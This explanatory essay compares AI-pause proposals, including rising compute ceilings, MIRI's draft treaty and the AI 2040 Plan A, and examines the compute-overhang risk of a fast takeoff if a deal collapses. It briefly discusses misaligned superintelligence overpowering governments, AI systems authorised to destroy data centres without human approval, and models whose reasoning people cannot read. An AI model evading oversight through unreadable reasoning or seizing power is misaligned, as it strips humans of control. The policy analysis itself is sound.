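| New data centres that a rival country can disable | Developers can quickly use what has accumulated | Chips and forbidden algorithms, until somebody acts |

### A ceiling that rises

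Suppose a government ends the five-year ban in the earlier example by raising the legal limit a little at a time. Developers then never get a hundredfold jump in one day. Belrose's rejoinder is that they would still advance faster than if there had been no pause, and the arithmetic supports this. To return developers to their old path within *R* years, the ceiling has to rise each year by

*g* + *O*/*R*

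orders of magnitude, where *g* is normal growth and *O* is the overhang when the phase-out begins. In the example *g* is 0.4 and *O* is 2, so normal growth is 2.5x a year. A phase-out over two years means growth of 25x a year, one over five years means 6.3x, and one over ten years still means 4x. If the phase-out lasts as long as the ban did, developers fit two years of growth into each year. At the current 5.2x a year for frontier training compute, that would be 27x.

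But Belrose's point applies only if the government wants developers back on the old path. It could instead let the ceiling rise 2.5x a year indefinitely. Progress would then never exceed its normal pace, and the hundredfold gap would remain. But the government would have to defend a limit far below what developers could do, year after year. Belrose doubts that governments could keep this up, and that is a more serious problem for the design than the arithmetic.

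A ceiling can also rise from the start, without a full pause. If it doubles every year, the largest legal training run grows 8x in three years. Without the ceiling, developers could have grown their runs by up to 142x, so the gap is about 18x. Researchers also get to study each new level of AI before the next one arrives, which Belrose feared a pause would prevent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a different limit in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Frontier companies would have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Kokotajlo thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He offers it as a tentative idea for the United States to try before any deal with China.

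The advantage of this rule over a fixed cap is that the gap doesn't widen with time. If a government repealed it, companies could raise the research share from 20% to 50%, a 2.5x increase, whether the rule had lasted one year or ten. The drawback is that research compute keeps growing along with the total, so the rule slows AI without stopping it. A company could also put most of its 20% into a single enormous training run.

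### Fewer chips, or the same chips under watch

A limit on chip production targets the overhang objection's premise that other inputs keep growing during a pause, as does PauseAI's proposal to pause improvements in chips. Of the restraints compared earlier, the production limit leaves developers with the least to release suddenly.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.) The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track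 new chips from the factory onwards, but factories could keep making them.

The draft would therefore create a large overhang on its first day. Training OpenAI's o1 took perhaps 40 times as much compute as the proposed limit. Developers would already have enough chips to exceed the limit many times over, and chipmakers would keep delivering more. The ban on research would keep algorithmic improvements from accumulating too, but the draft relies mainly on the moratorium not ending. If the coalition held for 20 years and then broke up, its members would own 20 years' worth of new chips. A limit on chip production would make the draft depend much less on the moratorium lasting.

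### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, deliberately lets chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo heads, published it in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what its authors think governments should do. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the story, the United States and China agree to locate nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, puts the share they could find at 98.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries set a ceiling on what AI systems can do and raise it together. Companies must publish their research, and regulators forbid algorithms they consider too dangerous, so most progress comes from using more compute. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at systems about as able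 as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.

The authors expect publication to discourage research, since a company can't profit for long from a method its rivals can read about. One reader objected that being first would still be profitable. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

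Under Plan A, the world's AI compute grows about 5x a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3x and 2x a year from 2034 to 2040. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, after which countries limit their growth to 100% a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The rest live on a public dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the plan's economic projections overly optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if the gains were much smaller.

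Kokotajlo gives several reasons for holding back software while compute grows. A government can shut down a data centre, but "you can't really uninvent algorithms". He also suspects that most of the danger of misaligned AI comes from new kinds of system, and that running more or larger copies of a familiar kind adds only a little. Spare compute also lets developers use safe methods that are inefficient. For example, models that reason in readable text may need ten times as much compute as models that reason in ways people can't follow, but developers could meet that need if compute is growing tenfold every year or two.

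Plan A does not assume that the deal will last. Alexander points to New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The plan therefore tries to keep developers from using the new chips if the deal ends suddenly. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each can destroy the other's with less risk of starting a war. The new chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them permission to run. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Chips from before the deal would survive, so the race would restart with roughly the hardware it had when the deal began.

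The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### How fast a collapse would go

Tom Davidson of Forethought raised the overhang problem after seeing a draft. He compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it burns through the city much faster than it would have before they were built.

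Davidson takes his figures from the plan, in which compute grows about 100x by the start of 2033 and roughly another 100x by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and nobody destroyed the new chips, takeoff would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without a deal, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040 instead, takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day.

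The 2040 figure is less certain than the 2033 one, because Davidson uses the middle of the plan's range for growth after 2033. The bottom of the range gives a takeoff about 240 times as fast, and the top gives one about 1,600 times as fast. The estimate that a tenfold increase in compute makes research five times as fast matters even more. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which would make research only 3.2 times as fast.

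One reader objected that no amount of compute could compress a year of research into a day, because some steps take a fixed time. Researchers might find ways around most of these delays, but they would have to find them all at once, with no time to check that they worked. The table applies these assumptions to a takeoff that would otherwise last a year. In the last column, Davidson's figures are unchanged, but four weeks of the year are waiting time that nobody can shorten.

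| When the deal collapses | Extra compute | Davidson's figures | Square-root assumption | Davidson's figures plus four weeks of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100x | 15 days | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 14 hours | 4 days | 4 weeks |

With four weeks of waiting, the second hundredfold increase shortens the takeoff by less than two weeks. Most of the shortening happens in the first three years of building. The reader's objection greatly weakens the 2040 figure, but a takeoff of four to six weeks would still be much too fast for a legislature to respond to, and probably for safety researchers. Kokotajlo doesn't dispute the basic problem. In his example, a superintelligence that was a year away in 2029 might be a month away in 2033.

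Algorithms would also accumulate. Companies publish methods that regulators then forbid, so anyone who broke the deal could adopt all of those methods at once. Through the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough chips for a fast takeoff, so each would have more rivals to fear and a stronger temptation to move first.

### How much the added danger matters

Davidson argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If AI is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster takeoff can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, because shortages of compute would prevent a runaway takeoff, then building so many chips under Plan A could allow a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

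This can be put as a condition. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, *h* the risk if the deal holds and *f* the risk if it fails. The deal reduces the overall risk only if its chance of failing is below

(*r* − *h*) ÷ (*f* − *h*)

Take *h* as 5% throughout. The other numbers are also invented.

| Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal fails | The deal helps if its chance of failing is below |
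| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 40% | 70% | 54% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% |

A pessimist should accept Plan A even if it will almost certainly collapse, while an optimist should want it only if it is very likely to hold. Davidson's critique therefore matters most to the people who were already least worried, many of whom would reject such an expensive deal anyway. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan and thinks AI progress will have to slow at some point.

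### Whether governments would destroy their own data centres

Plan A addresses the overhang problem only if governments would actually disable the chips. Davidson doubts that they could always detect a breach and respond within days, but he worries most about whether they would be willing to disable the chips at all.

Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage countries from punishing a breach, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. The loss would be certain, immediate and enormous. It would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could quickly rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far stronger resistance to destroying them.

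China would have a further reason to hesitate to enforce the deal if the United States broke it, because enforcement would leave China with much less compute relative to the United States. Under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China would have 20%. If both lost their new data centres, they would fall back on chips stored from before the deal, of which the United States would own 80% and China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

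Kokotajlo replies that the losses are meant to be huge. If destruction caused only small losses, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He thinks they should do it only to stop something they fear even more, such as a rival about to build a superintelligence that could overpower them. He grants that a new president might press ahead while other countries, only half convinced of the danger, did nothing. But he argues that those countries would have had several years to study the risk and would have judged it to be fairly low. He considers that much better than the present course.

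This reply depends on governments judging the risk correctly, and Kokotajlo calls bad decisions by regulators his number one concern. If governments underestimate the danger, they leave the chips running and the whole overhang remains available. The mechanism protects people from a breach that frightens everybody, such as an open race for military dominance, but much less from an honest mistake about whether a system is safe.

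Governments might also disagree about whether a breach had happened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree among themselves. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes beyond leaders bargaining with and threatening each other. A country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's might even destroy the rival's compute to gain an unrelated advantage. A co-author of the plan replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than no deal.

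To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable. But governments would have to trust AI with a decision that could ruin their economies, and the deal exists because they can't yet trust it that far.

### Holding back hardware instead

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Developers would use the permitted improvements as they came, so little overhang would accumulate. If the deal collapsed, companies could start building chips again, but this would take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning and completion. A hundredfold expansion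 would therefore take about two years longer.

Davidson acknowledges two main drawbacks of limiting hardware. First, better software is more likely to leak to secret projects than better chips are. Stronger security would reduce this risk, and so would favouring methods that work only with a great deal of compute. Second, if developers have to get more out of a fixed number of chips, they may turn to efficient models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson expects researchers will have to learn to align such models eventually, but they might have to do it sooner, with weaker AI to help them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that software is much less predictable than hardware, because someone might discover a way for AI to learn from far less data.

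| | Hold back software (Plan A) | Hold back hardware (Davidson) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute available if the deal collapses | Up to 10,000x more by 2040, unless somebody destroys it | About the same as at the start |
| Unused algorithms | Forbidden methods accumulate | Few, since developers use the permitted ones |
| Secret projects | Gain less, if regulators really do slow research | Gain from leaked software |
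| Reading a model's reasoning | Easier, because developers can afford wasteful methods | Harder, because efficiency matters more |
| Changing course later | Requires destroying valuable data centres | Requires building new ones |

Davidson bases his preference on the last row. He argues that nobody yet knows which approach is safer, so governments should start with the one that is easier to reverse. If they hold back hardware and find that efficient models are too hard to understand, they can permit more chips. But if thousands of data centres are built and governments then find that they can't enforce the deal, the centres' owners will fight to keep them.

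Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. But he thinks Davidson's approach is the one that is hard to reverse, since AI systems would never lose an ability once developers had published the method behind it. Both have a point, because governments can destroy chips but may not dare to, and they can't destroy an idea at all. Davidson's approach is clearly better at limiting overhang. It is safer overall if a sudden collapse is a bigger danger than a secret project with good software and few chips.

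Other readers of the plan wanted to go further. One proposed letting algorithms improve while severely restricting the supply of compute, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive the agreement. This reader thought regulators could slow algorithmic progress by at most half, but was much more confident that they could control physical objects.

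One of the plan's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But the author worried that a secret project would matter more in a world without other advanced chips, since it could improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 while no one else made progress. The reader replied that a country willing to destroy its own factories would probably be too afraid of AI to run such a project, and that chips wear out after about five years.

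Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down completely. Kokotajlo is not proposing a shutdown now, mainly because he expects it to break down sooner or later. He says he might change his mind if he became convinced that governments could make agreements that last for decades.
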